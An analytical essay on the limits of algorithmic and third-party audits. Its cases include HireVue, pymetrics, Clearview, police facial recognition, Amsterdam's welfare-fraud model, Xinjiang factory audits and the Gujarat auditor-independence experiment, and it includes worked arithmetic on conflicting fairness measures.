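The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy run by Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers its work in April and May of that year on HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including students recruited on campus. Candidates answer questions on camera and play psychometric games, and software scores them in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. In the case ORCAA considered, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

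ORCAA wrote that its review was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". It left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds for a single client to predict outcomes such as sales. The case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA also considered accuracy only where it affected fairness. It checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which is different from predicting who will do the job well.

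The audit omitted a lot by excluding custom assessments. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had "thousands of customized models" and that they were not interchangeable. If so, a good result for a pre-built assessment is weak evidence about any of the customized models.

ORCAA calls its method "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail and how those failures would affect them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and agreed on steps to address them. ORCAA also reviewed documents about how HireVue built and tested its models, but according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, it did not look at the code or the training data. Lindsey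 Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* that the company had not restricted ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis it asked for. Both accounts can be true if HireVue's own staff ran the analyses, which would make this indirect verification.

The audit did uncover a problem that a standard bias calculation could have missed. About 5% of videos contained too little for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to human reviewers. The referral rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring these answers with software, and the gap closed. It is less clear whether the change helped the candidates, because ORCAA gives no figures comparing the software's scores for short answers with human reviewers'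 scores.

When ORCAA did its audit, HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It was also still removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for its annual review. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made.

### What the company announced

In its press release of 12 January, HireVue (2021) reported ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." ORCAA's sentence begins "The assessments" and comes from a report about HireVue's pre-built assessments. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, which is a common way to clarify a quotation, but the change made a finding about one use of one product look like a finding about everything HireVue sold.

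The next sentence of the release did say that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates. But it called this "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be representative. The release did not mention that the audit excluded custom assessments or that ORCAA had not checked the fixes.

At first, people who wanted to read the report had to accept a legal agreement. Alex Engler, a fellow at the American think tank Brookings, criticised HireVue in a *Fast Company* article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler explained that he could not quote the relevant passages because the agreement barred him from sharing the document. Journalists could therefore quote HireVue's summary but not the warnings that contradicted it. The restriction had ended by April 2022, when HR Brew reported that the full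 report was available to download.

### Was it misuse?

Engler argued that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, which had not examined the products critics had objected to, those that used facial analysis or predicted job performance. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that HireVue was turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral". Engler also had doubts about the audit itself. In the Brookings study *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he suggested that under clear professional standards ORCAA's work might count only as a case study or review.

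Parker rejected the charge of misrepresentation in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue also pointed out that its release had named the use case and that it had made the report available. Accounts differ on who wanted a narrow audit. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case to keep the discussions concrete, whereas Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. The report states only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. A good result would be somewhat reassuring about the other cases if the chosen one was harder, but nobody showed that it was, and custom assessments predict different things.

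HireVue also deserves some credit for commissioning an audit at all. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Kahn (2021) called the company a pioneer and an example for other businesses, but acknowledged that public relations may have been part of the motive. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that any problems with how HireVue released the results were partly due to the lack of legal standards.

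ORCAA stated the limits of its work clearly near the start of its report, but some of its findings were easy to misuse. The sentence HireVue quoted doesn't name the product it refers to. Another finding is that HireVue ensures "every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA may have meant every pre-built assessment, but it didn't say so.

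### The steps from audit to advertisement

The HireVue case shows how a company can get from a limited audit to a broad claim:

1. Choose the scope. The audit covered an assessment for early-career candidates and left out the products that critics had complained about most.
2. Choose the measure. HireVue was already testing its models against the four-fifths rule before ORCAA arrived, so the main bias test was one the company had designed its models to pass.
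3. Publish the conclusion without its limits. The press release quoted the favourable finding and described the case as representative.
4. Restrict the evidence. Readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could check the claim, and could not share what they found.

Most of these steps can have good reasons. A small audit is cheaper, the four-fifths rule comes from regulators, and a report may contain trade secrets. There is no evidence that HireVue planned the whole sequence. The third step turns a partial audit into audit-washing, and the fourth makes it harder to detect. Readers may notice a narrow scope because it is usually described in words, but the effect of a measure is much harder to see.

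### How the measure decides the result

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 300 are. A tool selects 400 people from each group, of whom 360 from A and 180 from B are qualified.

An auditor who compares selection rates finds that the tool selects 40% of each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the tool selects 72% of the qualified people in group A (360 of 500) and only 60% of those in group B (180 of 300). Among unqualified people, it selects 8% in A (40 of 500) and 31% in B (220 of 700). The company could truthfully advertise the equal selection rates, while a critic could use the other results to accuse it of bias against either group.

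The vendor might try to fix this by changing how the tool treats group B. The table shows two attempts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B, original tool | Group B, first fix | Group B, second fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 40% | 27% | 24% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 72% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 8% | 31% | 8% | 3% |
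| Share of those selected who are qualified | 90% | 45% | 79% | 90% |

The first fix gives qualified people the same chance of being selected in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people. But the tool now selects only 272 people from B, so the impact ratio falls to 0.68 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. A selected candidate from B is also less likely to be qualified than one from A. The second fix removes that difference by selecting fewer unqualified people from B, but then an unqualified person is more likely to be selected in A than in B.

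No amount of engineering can make all four rows match, unless the tool selects nobody. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the chance that the tool selects a qualified person, and f the chance that it selects an unqualified one. Then

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the selection rates differ by

(q for A − q for B) × (t − f)

In the first fix, the gap is (0.5 − 0.3) × (0.72 − 0.08) = 0.128, the difference between 40% and 27.2%. It disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified people, or if t equals f, in which case the tool is no better than random selection. Even a perfect tool, which selected all the qualified people and nobody else, would select 50% of A and 30% of B, giving an impact ratio of 0.6.

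The last row of the table conflicts with the two above it for a similar reason. If the tool makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, more of the people it selects will be unqualified, proportionally, in the group with the smaller share of qualified people. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for tools that give scores. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of being qualified in each group, qualified people have the same average score in each group, and unqualified people have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly.

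These theorems don't determine which measure is right. That depends partly on whether the difference between the groups is real. "Qualified" usually means someone gave the person a good rating, and if those ratings were biased against group B, equal selection rates may be fairer than they look in the table. If the ratings are sound, the 120 qualified people from B whom the original tool didn't select have a strong complaint. An auditor can report several measures but has to judge which of them a tool must satisfy.

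Hiring companies have known for years that the four-fifths rule covers only part of fairness. In Fortune (2019), HireVue called the rule the legal standard but acknowledged "broader questions about fairness". Frida Polli, who ran the hiring company pymetrics, called it a "minimum standard" and said that most common hiring practices fail it.

An audit's result depends on the rule for passing as well as the measure. According to ORCAA, HireVue's policy was to withhold an assessment if a disparity was both large enough to matter in practice and statistically significant. If 30 of 40 men and 20 of 40 women passed, the women's pass rate would be 0.67 times the men's, but the policy treats a sample this small as inconclusive on whether the disparity is large enough to matter. HireVue could still release the assessment, with a recommendation not to use it to reject people.

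### An audit that published its limits

Polli's company, Pymetrics, had its own audit in the summer of 2020. It screens applicants with games. For each client, it trains a model on the game results of high-performing employees, typically 50 to 100 of them, then looks for applicants who play similarly. It claimed to test every model against the four-fifths rule before release, using the results of more than 10,000 other players whose race and sex it knew.

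In 2021 Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, described how a team from Northeastern University had checked this claim. They set out five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could corrupted or deliberately biased training data get an unfair model past the test?
- Are there safeguards against mistakes or sabotage by pymetrics' own staff?
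- Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the result?

The auditors read the source code, used a real client's data and did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex. When they supplied manipulated employee data, either the software corrected the bias or the model failed the test. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The company's method of filling in missing game results affected some groups more than others, though not enough to change the outcome. The auditors could not directly check whether the 10,000 players resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

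The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of limits. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women, a test New York's law now requires. Pymetrics had been interested in examining such groups, but according to the paper, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to legal disputes. They also didn't test whether the games identify people who would be good at the job. A tool like the one in the worked example, which selects 40% of each group but favours qualified people from group A, could have passed this audit.

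The scope and the measure were therefore about as narrow as in HireVue's case, but the auditors were much more open about them. The final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, lists the main exclusions on its first page. Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits* also has the contract, budget and work plan, which show that pymetrics paid for the work. The auditors withheld one section of the report because it described the company's training method in detail, and referred readers to the paper for a version without the trade secrets. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents the audit as an example of accountability done well, but notes that the only sanction was the publication of the results.

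Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) strongly criticised the audit in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They objected that pymetrics had funded the research and helped set its limits, and that four of the audit paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for the company. The critics doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. The auditors had some protection from the company's influence, because the contract let them publish unfavourable results and they wrote the final report without pymetrics' staff. These safeguards answer the charge that the company controlled the findings better than they answer another objection, that the auditors accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness.

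Young and colleagues found that pymetrics marketed its product as "independently audited" and left out every limit the auditors had stated. The auditors' openness therefore did not prevent the audit from being presented as broad approval. An employer who sees only the advertisement won't know that nobody tested whether the games pick good workers, although the auditors state this on the first page of their report.

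## Can a sound audit lend legitimacy to a harmful or undemocratic purpose?

Pymetrics' advertising left out the limits of its audit, and disclosing them would have fixed much of the problem. Some critics of auditing argue that a competent and honest audit can lend legitimacy to a purpose the auditor never examined, however fully its limits are disclosed. An auditor compares evidence with criteria, and the criteria mostly concern how well a system does its job: how often it makes mistakes, who suffers from them, and whether those people can appeal. A system can meet all of these criteria even if no one should be doing the job at all. People may then take the result as a reason to accept the job itself.

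The logic of this argument is hard to dispute, since an auditor can't reject a purpose that the criteria take for granted. But the argument also assumes that a good result makes people more willing to accept the purpose, which only evidence can settle.

### A Mulching Proposal

The best-known version of the argument is *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as researchers helping an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns elderly people into food. The company has run out of volunteers. Its new algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, picks out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The researchers set out to make this system fair, accountable and transparent, three principles common to many standards for ethical algorithms.

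The engineers begin by testing the algorithm for fairness on 900 people. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender for death, but only 3.2% of white transgender women. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups are between 41% and 57%, which the paper calls "far fairer". The rate for the white men hasn't changed, so the gap has narrowed only because the algorithm now selects more people from every other group. If the groups were the same size, the share of people selected would have risen from 9% to 50%.

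For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects anyone who objects to a human operator. The victim's family gets 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company supplies another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm considered. The company also sets up a website where the public can try the model, and promises not to sue outside researchers who audit it.

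One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a system is ethical if it meets these three principles. Near the end, Keyes and colleagues themselves point out that their approach treats a moral problem as a fault in implementation, and that their collaboration could be condemned for giving the company a "stamp of scientific approval".

The satire doesn't show that a good audit would pass such a system. Murder is illegal, so an auditor who had to check legal compliance could reject the system on that ground alone. A ten-second appeal would fail a serious test of accountability. Even after the fairness improvements, the share of people spared ranges from 43% to 59% across groups, a ratio of 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. The example also depends on a purpose that every reader rejects, whereas people sincerely disagree about many real systems.

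*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire for language models. Its fictional product can be steered towards any society's values, so a society that looks down on women or immigrants could choose to mulch them instead of the elderly. This version satirizes the assumption that a model is acceptable once it reflects its users' values.

### Clearview AI's accuracy panel

Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from billions of photographs that the company copied from social media and other websites. A three-person panel tested it in October 2019, and *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) states that the software "rated 100% accurate" across all racial and demographic groups.

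Clearview's panel said it had used the same basic method as the ACLU, which in 2018 used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software produced 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. The panel searched Clearview's own database of 2.8 billion images for 834 federal and state legislators, looked at the top two results for each, and found no mistakes.

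The change of database made it a different test. The ACLU was looking for false matches between legislators and people who had been arrested. Clearview's database probably already held other pictures of the legislators, so each search had a correct answer. The ACLU asked in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product* how often the software returns a false match when the person isn't in the database, and the panel had no answer. By the rule of three, 834 successes put an upper bound of 0.36% on the failure rate, but only for people who, like these legislators, are photographed clearly and often.

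Haskins and Mac, reporting for BuzzFeed News, found the panel's report in Clearview's pitch to the police in North Miami. The panel was a former chief judge of New York State, an AI entrepreneur and an urban analyst, none of whom appeared to have expertise in facial recognition. The judge said he wasn't paid and that an acquaintance who co-founded Clearview had introduced him to the company. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the much larger database had made the test harder. He is partly right, because a larger database contains more lookalikes. Clearview took the ACLU's name off its website in January 2020 after the ACLU complained, but it continued to claim that independent experts had "certified" the software.

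This audit was not sound, and a better one could have resolved most of these complaints. But the ACLU also raised an objection that no accuracy test could answer. It wrote that "accurate or not", the product would end privacy as we know it, and that the public should decide whether the government may use it at all. The ACLU was partly responsible for this problem, because it had attacked Rekognition for its errors. That gave the industry a criterion to meet, and Clearview could then present a good score as an answer to its critics.

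### Police tests of live facial recognition

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. It commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, with money from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory sent volunteers through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, then replayed the video against watchlists that included the volunteers' photographs (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

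This was a much more serious test than Clearview's. At its default setting, the software recognised 89% of the people on the list and, with a list of 10,000, wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Mansfield set criteria for "equitability", meaning broadly equivalent outcomes across demographic groups, and concluded that the system met them at that setting. At lower settings, which accept weaker matches, significantly more Black subjects had false matches than Asian or white subjects. Mansfield therefore recommended the default setting or higher.

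Pete Fussey, a sociologist who has advised the British government on facial recognition, objected in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the Met was drawing firm conclusions from very little data. At the default setting, only seven test subjects had any false matches. If the test had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white subjects, and all three groups faced the same risk, at least five of the seven would be Black only 4.5% of the time, so an auditor would need to see roughly five to call the difference significant. But if Black subjects faced three times the risk of each other group, five or more of the seven would be Black only 42% of the time, so a test of this size would miss a threefold difference more often than it found one.

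The Met uses a stricter setting, at which the laboratory found no false matches. Errors are certainly rarer at that setting, but a test that produced none can't show which group they would affect most. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says the cameras captured more than 3 million faces in 2025 and raised only 12 false alerts.

The laboratory also tested the software without the officers who decide what to do about an alert. In February 2024 the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

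Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost in April 2026, but the judgment was narrow. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, explain that the claimants argued only that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion. They accepted that the police had the power to use the technology and didn't ask whether its use was proportionate. The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the technology's "merits and demerits", which are for the public authorities to weigh. The legal scholar William Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the court did not consider whether the technology was necessary, heard little argument about discrimination, and declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends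 to appeal.

According to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*, Rowley called the ruling a "victory for public safety", and the Met said the laboratory had found its system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the settings the force uses. Both statements have some basis, but together they make the support for the programme sound broader than it is, because neither the laboratory nor the court had decided whether the police should scan millions of faces.

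In Essex, a bias test briefly interrupted police use of live facial recognition. Computer Weekly reports that a University of Cambridge study, published on 12 March 2026, found the force's system significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than others. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, pointed out that an offender walking past the cameras was therefore more likely to be caught if they were Black. The force paused its deployments. By 20 March it had revised its policies, updated the software and was ready to resume, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). The software update doesn't address the group's broader objection that live facial recognition as a tool of general mass surveillance "has no place in a democracy".

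### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam went much further than most governments in testing a system it wanted to use. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model that would score every welfare application and pick out those worth investigating. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

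In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables that the council had criticised, and continued the experiment.

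The city also argued on grounds of proportionality that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. It made this argument in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in a public list of government algorithms. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. The city was concerned with how many of the other 970 people it would investigate for no reason, while the council asked whether the city should profile all 1,000 to find the 30. Better accuracy can't settle the council's question, because even a perfect model would have to score everyone.

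The city also chose the measure of fairness, which was that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. A different measure would have reversed the finding, because among the people the model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city adjusted the training data until the gap on its chosen measure almost disappeared, although the model became less fair to full-time parents. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

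The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations had mostly increased, while the chance of finding a problem had barely changed. The city, however, wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

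Defenders of auditing can fairly claim this as a success, since testing stopped a flawed system before the city adopted it. But the city dropped the system 20 months after the people's representatives had asked it to. A good bias result had allowed the project to continue over their objections, and after the bad one, some staff wanted another year to improve the model. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city might well have kept the system. The objections may still have influenced the final decision. In the month of the decision, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the team, told the city that it had not shown the system to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk.

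The elected city council had little say until late in the process. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, told the Pulitzer Center that the council was "being informed" about the pilot in the month it was due to start, rather than asked to vote on it. She thought the careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile people at all.

Stopping Smart Check didn't make the process fair either. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often in the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. Without the audit, the city would have had no figures on its caseworkers to compare with the model.

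### Factory audits in Xinjiang

An auditor may also face a purpose so harmful, and conditions so restrictive, that refusing is the only honest option. The clearest example comes from factory inspections rather than AI. Clothing brands and retailers hire auditors to check that their suppliers don't use forced labour. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the state has subjected millions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to serious abuses, and workers could not speak freely to inspectors.

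Companies still used the audits to justify working with suppliers. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) reports that the American retailer Costco said it had relied on a factory audit when it ordered baby pyjamas from Hetian Taida, a supplier with a record of abuses. The Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsibly grown cotton, cited an audit by the French firm Bureau Veritas to justify its work with another company. Zenz and Nova warn that when auditors claim to have ruled out forced labour without candid interviews, abuses may continue that would otherwise have stopped.

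In September 2020 five organisations said they would no longer provide labour audits in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas, Germany's TÜV SÜD, Italy's RINA, and the American organisations Sumerra and Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production. Three of them had previously carried out or commissioned audits there, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, reported that the heavy police presence made independent inspection almost impossible, and that the authorities had detained some auditors. In October the Better Cotton Initiative announced that it would stop all its activities in the region (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

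The auditors were supposed to look for forced labour, among other things, but they couldn't collect the evidence, which is a different problem from the one in *A Mulching Proposal*. The usual method was also badly suited to finding forced labour. In a separate article, Human Rights Watch (2020) quoted ELEVATE, a company that had conducted more than 10,000 such audits, as acknowledging that they "are not designed to capture" violations of this kind. An inspector who visits one factory may see orderly dormitories and signed contracts without learning that the state gave the workers no choice about being there.

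After five well-known auditors refused to work in Xinjiang, brands could no longer cite them, but audits in the region continued. In March 2024, 62 groups protested against a later audit of a car plant there owned by a joint venture of Volkswagen and the Chinese company SAIC. Their statement, *Social Audits Fail to Identify State-Imposed Forced Labour* (Uyghur Human Rights Project, 2024), called on auditors and certifiers to stop all such work in Xinjiang. When only some auditors refuse, a company can look for another.

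### What critics want auditors to examine

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury want auditors to ask whether the intentions behind a hiring tool are well founded, not only whether it works as intended. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned in 2023 that relying on audits could entrench the technology industry's power and draw attention away from structural reforms.

Birhane and colleagues count surveillance and concentrated power among the harms that audits fail to capture. Better accuracy can make these harms worse. A face search engine that never made a mistake would not get anyone wrongly accused, but it would give its owner more power to find people who don't want to be found.

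In 2026 Ragnedda and Ruiu, who criticised the health-care model that predicted costs instead of illness, proposed adding a "power test" that examines who controls a system and who benefits from it. An auditor can establish some of this, such as who owns the data, who can switch the system off and who receives the savings. In Amsterdam, asking who benefits might have led to de Zwart's suggestion that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. An auditor could estimate how many there are, but whether the city should spend its money on finding them or on catching fraud is a political choice.

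Defenders of auditing reply that audits supply facts that opponents of a system need. Their best example is Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The worst product misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. This looked like a quality problem that the companies could fix, and Keyes and colleagues cite the study as a precedent for their own fairness test. But the ACLU cited the study as evidence against Clearview, in the same article that demanded a public decision on face surveillance. The ACLU also reports that, after its own test of Rekognition, cities across the United States began to ban government use of face recognition, starting with San Francisco. Many groups had campaigned for those bans, so it's hard to say how much the test contributed.

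Gender Shades was useful to opponents largely because the products failed. A failure counts against using a system whatever its purpose, but a pass removes only one objection. An argument based on errors also gets weaker as the software improves, as campaigners found in Essex.

Some evidence supports the claim that audits legitimise bad purposes, but less than its proponents often assume. Clearview, the Met and the clothing brands all cited favourable results in public. This shows that they thought the results would persuade someone, but not that any police force bought Clearview's product because of the panel, or that Londoners accept the cameras because of the laboratory. De Koning's remark in Amsterdam is stronger evidence because it comes from an official explaining why the project could go ahead. Audits also often have no visible effect in either direction. Birhane and colleagues reviewed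 341 academic audit studies and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### Questions for auditors and questions for others

Auditors can also examine some aspects of a system's purpose. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with people's privacy only if doing so is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as preventing crime. An auditor can gather much of the evidence for this test. The table applies the test to live facial recognition.

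| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the software flag the wrong person, and does this happen more in some groups? | An auditor with enough data |
| What do officers do after an alert? | An auditor who observes deployments and checks the records |
| Would ordinary police work lead to as many arrests? | An auditor who can make a fair comparison |
| Does the policy limit officers' discretion as the law requires? | A court |
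| Are the extra arrests worth scanning millions of faces? | Parliament, after hearing from the people affected |

The comparison with ordinary police work is often missing. The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests, and mentions that crime in the area fell by 10.5%. An auditor could compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, and check how many of the 173 people the police would have found anyway. The result might show that the cameras were unnecessary. If they proved useful, someone would still have to decide whether that justified the intrusion.

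It also matters who makes that decision. Amsterdam completed a human rights impact assessment as well as its bias tests, so the city had considered more than accuracy. But the officials who wanted the system also judged whether it was proportionate, and the welfare recipients could only advise them. Asking an auditor to assess necessity too would not have changed that. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the system. That may be true, but people haven't been meaningfully consulted if they can only approve.

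Courts and elected bodies have limits too. The judges in the Met's case could rule only on what the claimants had argued, and Amsterdam's council learned of Smart Check after years of work on it. An auditor can help by listing the questions the audit didn't settle and the body responsible for each. In London, the laboratory could have written that it had measured the software's accuracy but hadn't assessed whether the police needed it.

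The British government now plans to divide these tasks by law. In November 2026 it announced that police technologies must pass independent tests for bias, that a specific law will require facial recognition to be proportionate, and that a new watchdog will be able to ask courts for injunctions against forces that break the rules. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he noted that the government had not yet explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, or who would decide whether a use was acceptable.

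## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

The British plan depends on independent tests, but Clearview and pymetrics also described the people who had checked their products as "independent". The word usually means only that the auditor belongs to another organisation. The auditor may still need the company for its next contract, access to the system or permission to publish.

### How dependence arises

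The company usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. Suppose an audit earns $100,000 a year. Each year the company renews a lenient auditor's contract with probability 0.8, and a strict auditor's with probability 0.5. If r is the probability of renewal, the auditor can expect to earn from later audits

fee × r ÷ (1 − r)

This comes to $400,000 for the lenient auditor and $100,000 for the strict one. Being strict costs the auditor $300,000, even though the company never paid for a particular result.

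In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) worry especially about small assessors that get their income from a single AI company. Individual assessors can also have personal reasons to be lenient. Some come from AI companies and still hold shares that they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work later for the company they assess.

Auditors who take no money from a company still need it to give them access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. After its Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that worry about future invitations can affect how evaluators word a report.

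A company can also control what the auditor publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, but he wanted Anthropic to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. He ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

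Finally, an auditor may be judging its own work. If a consultancy helps a developer design its safety controls and then audits them, a bad result would embarrass the consultancy as well as the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these arrangements makes auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A court had required highly polluting plants there to have yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state's pollution board.

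The formal safeguards were strong. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. So many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

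The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
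4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the results. A negative score meant that the auditor had reported less pollution than the college found.

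Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit and 73% in the narrow range between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

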